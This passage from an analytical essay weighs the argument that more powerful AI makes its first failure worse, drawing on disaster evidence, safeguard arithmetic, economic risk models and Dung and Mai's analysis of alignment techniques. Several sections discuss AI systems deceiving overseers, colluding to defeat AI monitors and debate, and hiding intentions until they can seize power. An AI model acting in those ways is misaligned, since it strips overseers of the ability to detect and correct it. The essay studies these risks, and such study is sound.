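Some of the residents who died after evacuation would have died anyway, because people in nursing homes are usually old and often ill. Estimating how many deaths the move caused requires knowing how many residents would normally die. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) therefore used the records of 715 people who had entered five homes during the five years before the accident. *Public health after a nuclear disaster* describes a larger study, which followed 1,215 elderly residents of care facilities until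 2013. The risk of dying was 3.37 times as high for residents who evacuated as for those who stayed (95 per cent confidence interval 1.66 to 6.81). The homes that did not evacuate may have had healthier residents or more staff, but even the lower bound is a large increase.

No resident died of acute radiation sickness. Low doses of radiation harm people mainly by raising their risk of cancer years later, and many of these residents would have died of something else first. Moving was probably more dangerous for them than staying. The balance could be different for a child, who can cope better with a long bus journey and has many more years in which to develop cancer.

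Indirect deaths across Fukushima Prefecture rose above 1,700. According to *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, most seem to have resulted from the physical and mental strain of living as evacuees. We cannot blame the fear of radiation for all of these deaths, since the earthquake and tsunami also drove people from their homes. To judge the effect of evacuating, we should compare the evacuation deaths with the radiation deaths that would have occurred if everyone had stayed, rather than with those that did occur, because they would have received higher doses by staying.

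The death toll also depends on which deaths officials count and when they stop counting. In Japan, "disaster-related death" is a legal term that determines whether a family can receive a condolence grant. The family has to apply, and a local committee decides. If the family never applies, the death may not be counted. Sawano complained that committees have no uniform standards and sometimes decide without a medical evaluation. For the three hospitals, the count would be 43 if it stopped immediately after the evacuation and 60 if it stopped after three months.

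Fukushima is strong evidence that how a disaster happens can affect its eventual death toll. A tsunami that killed the same number of people on the day but damaged no reactor would probably have led to fewer deaths afterwards. But the evacuation made the disaster worse by adding deaths, so it gives no reason to think that two disasters with the same final toll would differ in severity.

### Slow disasters and sudden ones

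The speed of the evacuation mattered at Fukushima because hospitals had to move very sick people with almost no preparation. On 22 April, the government ordered a further evacuation of areas with higher radiation but gave people a month to leave. With that much notice, a hospital can find beds and ambulances before it moves anyone.

A drought usually gives far more notice than that, because it can take months to become a famine. Yet droughts killed more people worldwide over the last century than any other weather or climate disaster, according to the American government's *National Integrated Heat Health Information System (NIHHIS)* page. This shows that a long warning is not enough unless people have food or money to act on it, or someone else helps them. It does not show that slowness makes a disaster more deadly, since droughts can affect huge areas and many of the victims were already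 poor.

Slow disasters also attract less attention, which can make help less likely. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* summarises their estimate that nearly 40,000 people have to die in a food shortage to get the same chance of coverage on American television news as one person killed by a volcano. Our World in Data also reports that a disaster in Africa needs 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to get the same coverage.

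Eisensee and Strömberg found that the United States was less likely to send relief when other big news events, such as the Olympic Games, crowded a disaster out of the news. The timing of the Olympics has nothing to do with how much help the victims need, so this is unusually good evidence that coverage itself affects relief, and that less coverage doesn't simply reflect less need for American help.

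This evidence is about attention, though, so a conclusion about speed requires another step. If food shortages get less coverage, and less coverage means less relief, then a famine will tend to get less help than a sudden disaster with the same death toll. Some of its victims may die as a result, although the study measured relief, not lives saved. Here too, the way a disaster happens would matter because it leads to more deaths later.

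Warning has a less clear effect on survivors' mental health. *Prevalence of mental disorders in adult populations from the Global South* compares rates of PTSD in the year after different natural hazards. The rate was 9.7 per cent after tropical cyclones, which forecasters can often see coming days ahead, and 27.7 per cent after earthquakes, which give almost no warning. That difference is consistent with warning protecting people, but the rate was 34.3 per cent after floods, many of which are also predictable. Floods may be worse than cyclones in other ways, for instance if they keep people out of their homes for longer.

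We can also fail to notice a slow disaster until it is over. The summer heat of 2003 killed about 70,000 people in Europe, most of them elderly. Doctors seldom record heat as the cause of death, so researchers estimated this toll by comparing deaths that summer with deaths in earlier years. An earthquake with the same death toll would have killed many children and young adults, so its victims would have lost more years of life. It would also have destroyed homes and hospitals, which the heat left standing.

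### Losing people and losing buildings

How long a place takes to recover depends partly on what it has lost. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared two kinds of damage to German science departments. In the 1930s, the Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, and some departments lost many more than others. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' facilities and spared others. Losing 10 per cent of a department's human capital (its scientists and their expertise) lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its physical capital lowered it by 0.05. Only the loss of scientists still reduced output in the long run.

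The dismissals and the bombs provide better evidence than most comparisons of disasters, because neither was a response to how well a department was doing. But many of the dismissed scientists went on working abroad, so the world lost less than their old departments did. If they had died instead, the departments would have suffered much the same loss, but science as a whole would have lost more.

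Destroying a city's buildings can do lasting harm to the people who grow up there, even if the city itself appears to recover. Allied bombing destroyed about a third of Germany's housing. *Children of War* (2009) compares age groups across cities that suffered more or less destruction, and finds lasting damage to the education and later working lives of people who were of school age during the war. The cities could rebuild their schools, but these children had already missed part of their education.

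The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the middle of the fourteenth century but left their fields, tools and houses intact. In England, labourers' real wages rose over the following century because there were fewer workers for the same amount of land. The population took more than two centuries to return to its earlier level. England therefore recovered much sooner when measured by wages than by population, though neither measure includes what the dead lost.

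## Does more power make the expected failure worse? The argument tested

How much harm a disaster does depends on its force and on how well people are protected. An earthquake that flattens one city may only crack the walls in another with stronger buildings. The Getting Worse premise implies that we should expect a more powerful AI to do more harm when it first fails. Whether that is true depends on how fast the possible damage grows and how fast people get better at stopping it.

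### How much protection has to improve

We can write the harm from a failure as

harm = raw damage × share that gets through

Raw damage is what the failure would do without safeguards, and the share that gets through is the fraction they fail to stop. Suppose safeguards stop none of the damage from today's system. If a later system could do twice as much damage, safeguards would have to stop half of it to keep the harm the same. If it could do a hundred times as much, they would have to stop 99 per cent. The required percentage is higher still if today's safeguards already work well.

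| Raw damage grows by a factor of | Share to stop, if safeguards stop nothing today | Share to stop, if they stop 90% today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

In every row, the harm from a failure stays the same only if the share that gets through falls by the same factor as the raw damage rises. If the share falls faster, more powerful systems do less harm when they fail, and Getting Worse is false.

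The climber example shows how demanding this is. Suppose each foot of a fall does 0.2 units of harm on pillows and 2 units on spikes, so pillows stop 90 per cent of the damage. A fall from four feet then does 0.8 or 8 units of harm, or 4.4 on average if the two landings are equally likely. A fall from forty feet does 8 units even if she is certain to land on pillows. If pillows covered all the ground, she could fall from up to 22 feet without suffering more than that average of 4.4 units. For the forty-foot fall to do less harm than that, the pillows must be more common and must also stop more than 94.5 per cent of the damage.

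In the earlier example, a 92 per cent chance of a soft landing was enough to justify continuing to climb. But the example assumed that pillows work much better for high falls (0.05 units of harm per foot) than for low ones (0.25). Without that assumption, more pillows of the same quality would not have justified continuing.

Averages can also make protection look better than it is. Suppose half of all failures could do 10 units of raw damage, of which 10 per cent gets through, and the other half could do 1,000 units, of which 50 per cent gets through. The expected harm is 250.5 units. Multiplying the average raw damage (505) by the average share that gets through (30 per cent) gives only 151.5, which is too low because safeguards work worst in the largest failures.

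### Can protection improve faster than danger?

Cappelen and colleagues group the replies to their argument into Optimism, Mitigation and Holism. Optimists think that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues argue that making disasters rarer is not enough, because a longer wait means that AI will be more powerful when the next disaster comes. This argument does not necessarily hold if there can be more than one disaster. Two failures that kill 60,000 people each are better than ten that kill 20,000 each, because they kill fewer people in total.

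Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* develops the optimists' idea with two feedback loops. In the first, capable AI systems help people build still more capable ones. In the second, people use AI systems they can safely control to make further development safer, measure its risks and restrain it when necessary. Optimists need the second loop to keep up with the first. This is far from certain, because the same AI researcher can work on either task and companies can usually earn more from a more capable product.

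Cappelen and colleagues describe three obstacles. One, which they call Bottlenecking, is that every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a power switch. If this sets a lower limit on the share of raw damage that gets through, harm must eventually rise as raw damage keeps rising.

One answer is to replace some of the human bottlenecks. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, says he thinks AI has arguably passed the level at which human supervision could keep it safe, but that developers can still improve its behaviour by using AI models to monitor other models. This works only as long as the monitors are honest. Barak sees little sign so far that models scheme or collude, but says that if they began to, it would be hard even to measure how well they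 were behaving.

The Perfection Barrier is that each improvement in safety is harder than the one before. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Doing damage doesn't require this precision. If cutting the share of damage that gets through by 90% takes exactly ten times the effort, people can keep up by increasing their effort in proportion to the raw damage. That is possible, since an AI that can do more damage can probably do more safety work too. But if the same cut takes twenty times the effort, a proportional increase is not enough.

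The dartboard comparison fits some safeguards better than others. A large enough pillow does not need exact placement, and cutting off a data centre's electricity does not require precise aim. Great damage can also be hard to cause. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak points out that killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller ones. But this is less reassuring about accidents, especially if people have already put AI in charge of power grids or weapons. Barak also warns that progress towards near-perfect safety can be slow. Aviation took about 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold, and he does not think AI developers have that long.

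Cappelen and colleagues call their remaining obstacle Equilibrium Fluctuation. Even if protection keeps pace with danger on average, it will sometimes fall behind. They imagine Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger, with disaster occurring the first time Superman falls behind. The later this happens, the worse the disaster, because Luthor is stronger by then. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) expect many such periods of danger, as AI systems gain abilities that existing safeguards do not fully control. If each period carried a 2 per cent chance of destroying humanity, the total risk over 50 of them would be about 64 per cent.

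However, the total grows this large only if the risk stays at 2 per cent. If it halved each time, from 2 per cent to 1 and then 0.5, the total would stay below 4 per cent however many periods there were. An optimist can accept that protection fluctuates, but must show that the bad periods become less dangerous quickly enough to keep the total low.

A harder problem for optimists is that failures tend to happen when safeguards are weak. Suppose safeguards let through 20 per cent of the damage in one month out of ten and 1 per cent in the other nine. The average across months is 2.9 per cent. But if nine out of ten failures happen in the weak months, the average across failures is 18.1 per cent, about six times as much. *Getting Worse* concerns how bad things will be when AI fails, so the larger figure is the relevant one.

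Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also suggest that good safeguards may not last. As long as AI systems are safe, developers will keep making them more powerful, and they may give up a little control in return for a lot more power, just as drivers with better brakes may choose to drive faster. But laws or customers could give developers reasons to choose differently.

### Safeguards that fail together

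Another answer to Bottlenecking is to use several safeguards, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. A single safeguard with a 1 per cent chance of failing leaves a risk of 1 per cent. Ten safeguards, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, leave a risk of one in 10 billion if their failures are independent. But if all ten fail in the same conditions, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as with just one of them.

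Even a small chance that one weakness defeats every safeguard greatly raises the total risk. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI system learns to deceive people in a way that defeats all ten safeguards, and that they otherwise fail independently. The total risk is then about 1 per cent, which is a hundred million times the one in 10 billion risk if they failed only independently. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

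Dung and Mai considered seven techniques for alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, deception that begins early in training and collusion between AI systems. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current practice:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely
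- a version of this in which an AI does the rating
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system

They judged that five of the seven conditions could defeat human feedback, and that the same five, along with collusion, could defeat the other two safeguards. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than one might expect from three safeguards.

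Combinations of more varied techniques look better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. This could expose a deceptive system, but it would fail if the debaters colluded. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. Collusion does not affect this technique, but early deception might. Both techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations, but none of the other six conditions could defeat both. That one condition could defeat all but one of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgments exploratory, and nobody has tested whether the two techniques work well together.

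Getting Worse is most plausible if the shared weaknesses become more likely as AI grows more powerful. A more capable system might be better at deceiving its overseers and might produce work they cannot check. Many safeguards would then fail together in the systems that could do the most damage.

This also affects estimates of humanity's overall chances. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four ways humanity might survive: AI progress stalls, people ban powerful AI, AI systems have harmless goals, or people can detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each has a 90 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the risk of destruction is one in 10,000. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the risk is 6.25 per cent, and if each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. Suppose instead that the first has a 90 per cent chance, but its failure is a bad sign for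 the others, which then have only a 50 per cent chance each. The risk is 1.25 per cent, 125 times as high as when all four have a 90 per cent chance.

### Do failures shrink or grow as AI improves?

Barak argues that the damage an AI can do depends on its power relative to others, not on its absolute power. His example is North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but today is poor and isolated. He thinks humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as long as friendly ones were stronger.

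This argument works better for conquest than for deaths. North Korea can't rule the world today, but it could kill far more people in a day with nuclear weapons than any country could have 200 years ago. A reader of Barak's essay similarly suggested that the number of people an evil person can kill has risen with technology. Barak also accepts that AI may help attackers and defenders by different amounts. If it helps attackers more, people would be less safe than they are today even if the balance of power stayed the same.

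In their responses to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a model to show why having many powerful AIs might be safer than having one. For example, suppose each AI has an even chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has an even chance of surviving. If there are many, about half will be aligned, and if the two groups bargain, the aligned AIs may secure about half of the world's resources, allowing humanity to survive. But the groups may fight instead. The misaligned AIs may also be able to destroy humanity easily, whatever the others do, and the aligned ones may be weaker if making them safe reduces their capabilities.

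Barak and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about whether failures will shrink or grow. In his post *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Barak argued that AI improves gradually, so people who use AI will also get better at defending themselves and at controlling later systems. He expects people to see many smaller failures before one that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that there is a gap between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Even if AI crosses this gap gradually, he argued, people will have tested their methods only on systems that could not kill everyone, and those methods will have to work on systems that can.

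Another commenter took Barak's view to imply that the largest likely failure is shrinking at least as fast as AI's capability is growing, which would make Getting Worse false. The commenter doubted that the largest likely failure is shrinking this fast, because current methods seem to make failures less likely without ruling out very large ones. Barak did not defend the claim, but replied that AI might become riskier over time, and that if it were on course to cause extinction, he would expect the harm it does to grow exponentially first.

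Barak can therefore accept Getting Worse. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about whether there will be warnings. In the climbing story, he expects several falls from increasing heights, which give the climber a chance to learn before a fatal one. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he judges that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In the formula, this means the share that gets through is falling more slowly than raw damage is rising. But the graphs illustrate his intuitions rather than measurements, so this is an informed opinion.

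Researchers might also stop getting useful warnings from smaller failures. One commenter imagined AIs that can reliably hide their intentions at a certain level of ability but cannot seize power until a much higher one. Between those levels, researchers would see no failures and could not tell whether a safety method had removed the bad intentions or only taught the AI to hide them better. Barak agreed that such deception is among the hardest problems to study. He still expects people to catch some of it, because many copies of AI systems from several companies will be in use, and some are likely to reveal their intentions.

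### Mitigation and the timing of failure

Those who favour Mitigation accept that AI will fail and try to make the failure less harmful, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think we should still do ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral if we know that an AI will infect someone with a dangerous virus tomorrow. But they think that the same three obstacles limit mitigation of the worst failures, and that the Perfection Barrier is even higher for mitigation than for prevention. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing in a rock, but cancelling the ripple would take extremely fine control. Some harms, such as death, cannot be undone at all.

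That is a good reason to doubt that people could repair the damage afterwards. But much mitigation limits harm while it is happening, using measures people set up in advance. A hospital that can switch to paper records can keep treating patients during a cyberattack, even if repairing the computers takes weeks.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that mitigation could make things worse by changing when failures happen. If it delays a failure, AI will be more powerful by then. Even if the average time to failure stays the same, making the time less predictable can raise the expected damage. Suppose raw damage is the square of the time at which the failure happens. A failure at time 10 then does 100 units of damage. An even chance of failure at time 5 or time 15 has the same average time, but the damage is either 25 or 225, for an average of 125. As with catastrophe aversion, a wider spread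 makes the expected result worse because each further step adds more harm than the last.

This calculation leaves out the harm that the mitigation prevents. If a measure spreads out the failure times in this way but also stops more than a fifth of the damage, the expected harm drops below 100. If it delays the failure from time 10 to time 12, the raw damage rises to 144, so the measure has to stop more than about 31 per cent of it to bring the harm below 100. Delay and unpredictability therefore increase the expected harm, but a measure that prevents enough damage can more than offset the increase.

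A ceiling on damage weakens the point about timing. If damage cannot exceed 150, a failure at time 15 causes damage of 150 instead of 225. The expected damage from an even chance of an early or a late failure is then 87.5, less than the 100 from a certain failure at time 10. In this example, spreading out the times raises the expected damage only if the ceiling is above 175.

Once a failure would do the maximum possible damage, delaying it only gives people more time to live. But if that maximum is human extinction, AI could become much more dangerous before reaching it. If a system could kill all 8 billion people, safeguards would have to cut the expected death toll by a factor of at least 800,000 to bring it down to 10,000.

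### Which accidents count as failures

Cappelen and colleagues' threshold of 10,000 deaths for an AI failure makes mitigation look less useful than it is. Suppose three accidents happen as AI becomes more powerful, and safeguards prevent 90 per cent of the deaths in each.

| | Early accident | Middle accident | Late accident | Total deaths | Deaths in the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
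| Without safeguards | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 270,000 | 20,000 (early) |
| With safeguards | 2,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 27,000 | 20,000 (late) |

The safeguards have saved 243,000 lives, but the comparison leaves out most of the accidents they made less harmful, because the definition treats those accidents as prevented. The first failure kills 20,000 people with or without them, so in this comparison the safeguards seem only to have delayed it until AI was more powerful.

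The threshold also means that no failure can kill fewer than 10,000 people. If a weak system can only just kill that many, a more powerful system's failure must kill at least as many. This makes Getting Worse look more plausible when we compare first failures by their death tolls. Cappelen and colleagues can reply that the premise is about the whole world, so the 243,000 saved lives count too. But then Getting Worse is false in this example, because the safeguards raise AI's power at the first failure and still make the world better.

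They have a stronger reply if the early accident would have persuaded people to stop developing powerful AI. Without safeguards, the later accidents would then never have happened, and the total would be 20,000 deaths, compared with 27,000 with safeguards. The argument is therefore strongest if the first failure ends the whole effort. A serious fall usually ends a climb, but AI development might continue after an accident that killed 20,000 people.

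### Looking beyond the first failure

Holists think we should judge safety measures by all their consequences, not only by their effect on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. We should obviously do so, even though the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, because the total death toll will fall from 432,000 to 430,000.

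Cappelen and colleagues classify Holism as a challenge to Comparison, the premise that safety measures raise AI's expected power at its first failure. But the terrorist example is a problem for Getting Worse instead. Saving the village does make the first attack larger, as Comparison would predict, but the example shows that a larger first attack need not mean a worse world.

They reply that we cannot be so sure what AI will do. A superintelligent AI might ignore humanity, as people mostly ignore ants, so a final catastrophe is not certain. An early disaster might also make later ones less likely, for example by leading the town to improve its security. Even a small effect could be enough. If the destruction of the village lowered the chance of the attack on the town by more than about 6.7 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than were lost in the village. They add that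 AI that seems safe may attract more funding, which could bring about a final catastrophe sooner.

Other Holists hope that people will learn from the first failure. A climber who has a minor fall may learn little, but one who breaks an ankle has to take the danger seriously. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it will also make every later climb worse. This assumes that one climb does not affect the next. Suppose that without chalk a climber falls early, suffers 5 units of harm and learns nothing, so her next fall does 30. With chalk she falls later and suffers 20, but she learns enough that her next fall does only 5. The chalk makes the first fall four times as bad but lowers the total harm from 35 to 25. However, if people can learn as much from a small accident as from a large one, it is better to have the small one early. So the possibility of learning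 does not by itself favour safety measures.

Some Holists instead emphasise the good that AI can do before it fails, such as curing diseases. Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. But uncertainty on both sides does not mean the benefits and harms cancel out. Suppose AI provides 10 units of benefit a year. If it fails after three years and does 40 units of harm, the world is 10 units worse off. If it fails after eight years and does 70 units of harm, the world is 10 units better off, even though the failure was much worse. The Holist would need good evidence that the real numbers are anything like this. If the later failure caused extinction, we would also have to count the loss of everything people would otherwise have enjoyed.

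### Handles, chalk and halting

Cappelen and colleagues concede that some safeguards would be worth having even though they raise the expected height of the fall. Suppose someone attaches handles to the cliff. They help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them to slow her fall. If a fall does 2 units of raw damage per foot and the handles prevent 95 per cent of it, a forty-foot fall does 4 units of harm, less than the 4.4 units we would expect from a four-foot fall with an even chance of landing on pillows or spikes. Getting Worse requires expected badness to match expected height in every case, so one option like this makes it false.

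We therefore have to ask whether a given AI safety measure is more like handles or chalk. Training with human feedback is partly like chalk. Dung and Mai point out that it makes models more useful as well as safer, so it may encourage people to rely on them for more important work. Monitoring is more like handles. Barak compares it to a burglar alarm, and thinks detecting dangerous uses of AI matters even more than getting models to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker has to get past a refusal only once but has to avoid detection every time. Detection can also reduce the harm by stopping an attack that has already begun.

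One commenter on a forum post about the paper asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. That is a little unfair, since the conclusion does not follow from Getting Worse alone, but the complaint is partly right. As the comparison between handles and chalk shows, anyone who applies Getting Worse to a particular safety measure has already assumed that the measure does not reduce harm enough to offset the extra power.

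Halting AI development is different from both handles and chalk. On the LessWrong page for the paper, a reader objected that a pause or halt is the main safety measure people are calling for, and that the climber is a poor comparison for Yudkowsky's proposals. A climber who stops at four feet can fall only from four feet, so a halt does not raise the expected height, and the Comparison premise is false of it. This limits the argument but does not refute it. Cappelen and colleagues already mention a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support.

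A halt would also give people time to improve safeguards while AI's power stayed the same. If raw damage stayed at 100 while researchers cut the share that gets past them from 40 to 20 per cent, the expected harm would fall from 40 to 20. Barak thinks society's lack of preparation for AI is perhaps the best argument for a pause. But he doubts a pause is feasible, and isn't confident that governments would use the time wisely. If they did nothing with it, the expected harm would be no lower when development resumed.

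## Economic models of whether protection keeps pace with danger

Economic growth, like a pause, makes people safer only if they use it to build safeguards. It brings more dangerous technologies, but it also gives people more money to spend on protection. Economists have built models to work out which effect is stronger.

Most of these models concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They describe its probability, not its size.

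### The hazard equation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, imagine a planner who decides how much of a society's potential consumption to give up for safety. The yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, called the hazard, is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

- δ is the hazard.
- A is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume.
- x is the share of A that people actually consume, so consumption is C = A × x. The rest goes on safety, either directly, as with pandemic detection, or through bans on risky products.
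- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk.
- α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

In their worked example, α is 1, β is 2 and δ̄ is 0.00012. Technology today stands at about 9 and people give up nothing for safety, so the hazard is about 0.11 per cent a year. Suppose technology then doubles to 18.

| Share consumed | Consumption | Yearly hazard |
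|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 0.22% |
| 71% | 12.7 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 9 | 0.05% |

The hazard doubles if people consume all the growth, and halves if they keep their old standard of living and spend it all on safety. They can consume about 40 per cent more than before without increasing the hazard.

This is possible only because β is larger than α. If it were smaller, the hazard would rise even if people spent all their growth on safety, and they could avoid catastrophe in the long run only by letting consumption fall towards zero. The condition resembles the one for keeping harm constant as raw damage rises, with A^α in place of the raw damage and x^β in place of the share that gets through. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger, and so that safeguards can keep up. They examine only whether people would choose to pay for them.

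### Why the hazard rises and then falls

That choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists call γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the less a rich person gains from another dollar. In the worked example, γ is 1.5 and the value of a year of life at consumption C is 2 − 2/√C.

A year of life is worth 1.33 at a consumption level of 9 and 1.67 at a level of 36, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 2. Quadrupling consumption therefore makes a year of life only 25 per cent more valuable, but it halves the welfare people lose by giving up 1 per cent of their consumption. Richer people have slightly more to lose by dying and can afford safety much more easily.

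At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises by 2 per cent a year along with technology. Spending on safety becomes worthwhile about 25 years from now, when the hazard has reached roughly 0.18 per cent. In the long run technology still grows by 2 per cent a year, but the share consumed shrinks by 1.2 per cent a year, so consumption grows by 0.8 per cent a year. The hazard falls by 0.4 per cent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

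A falling hazard does not guarantee a chance of long-term survival, because small yearly risks can add up without limit. In this model, humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if γ is above 1. In the worked example, that chance is about 65 per cent from today onwards. Some of the example's numbers were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so this figure is not a forecast.

Some evidence suggests that people put more into safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the growing share of spending on health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But people buy healthcare largely for themselves and their families, whereas protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing. Rising health spending is therefore only weak evidence that people will pay for protection against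 extinction.

### Would faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological growth usually lowers the total risk, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner become rich enough to pay for safety. In their worked example, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology stopped advancing, the hazard would never fall to zero and a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually.

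In the example, however, growth would become the safer choice only after more than two centuries. Humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century if technology stopped at today's level, compared with about 86 per cent if growth continued. Someone who cares mainly about their children and grandchildren could accept the model and still prefer to stop growth.

The conclusion also depends on where the danger comes from. State risk comes from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and builds up for as long as people have it. Transition risk comes from developing something new. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. Slower research adds state risk because people spend longer at each level of capability, but it does not change transition risk, which depends on how far AI advances.

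The transition risk might also depend on speed. Suppose researchers make the same advances in half the time. If this doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same. If it quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because nobody has time to check the results, the total doubles. If all the risk came from new developments, stopping research would be safest.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes it easier for faster growth to reduce even transition risk, partly because one safeguard can cover several dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases is one such safeguard, but protective equipment is not, because every laboratory needs its own. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

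### How much risk is extra consumption worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for the growth AI might bring. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

People should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10 per cent growth is ten times the 1 per cent risk. For an average American, a year of life is now worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. γ determines how much richer people must become before the ratio reaches 10.

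| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should not use the AI at all for any of these values of γ, because the growth is then only five times the risk and the ratio is already 6.

Jones also considers a one-time gamble when people first adopt AI. With γ at 2, they should accept up to a 4.9 per cent chance of extinction for 10 per cent growth. Even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1 per cent chance, because there is a limit to how much consumption could improve their lives.

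Longer lives raise the acceptable risk from AI far more than higher consumption does. If AI halved the death rate as well as producing 10 per cent growth, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. People would then be trading one risk of death against another, and extra years of life do not lose value as people gain more of them, the way extra dollars do.

Anyone who accepts the further-loss view should hesitate to rely on these results because, as Jones points out, his models treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Either gives each person a 10 per cent chance of dying. He accepts that many people would see a difference, and that this could justify more caution. In his models, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also makes everyone live longer,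 future generations share the benefit, and the acceptable risk can exceed 90 per cent.

An online extension of Jones's work, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing before deciding whether to use AI. Its author found an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### What safety is worth buying

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and calculates how much they should spend to make it safer. The answer depends on the product of three numbers: how effective the spending is, how large the risk is and how much people value their lives.

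In his central case, the risk of extinction after ten years is 1 per cent, and spending cannot remove half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, even if people care nothing for future generations. That would lower the risk only from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent, but it would be worth the money because people value their lives so highly.

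If the initial risk were below about 0.24 per cent and nothing else changed, the best policy would be to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Wealth therefore doesn't guarantee that people will pay for protection, since the protection available must also be effective.

### Attack and defence

Some protection depends on a contest in which attackers and defenders both invest more as technology improves. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. They found that in both cases, extra investment on both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

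A simple version of the software case shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently with equal success. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only those defenders missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

At first, better searching mostly helps attackers find flaws that nobody knew about. Later, defenders find nearly every flaw that attackers find. If AI improves both sides' searches equally, it could make software less safe for a while and then much safer.

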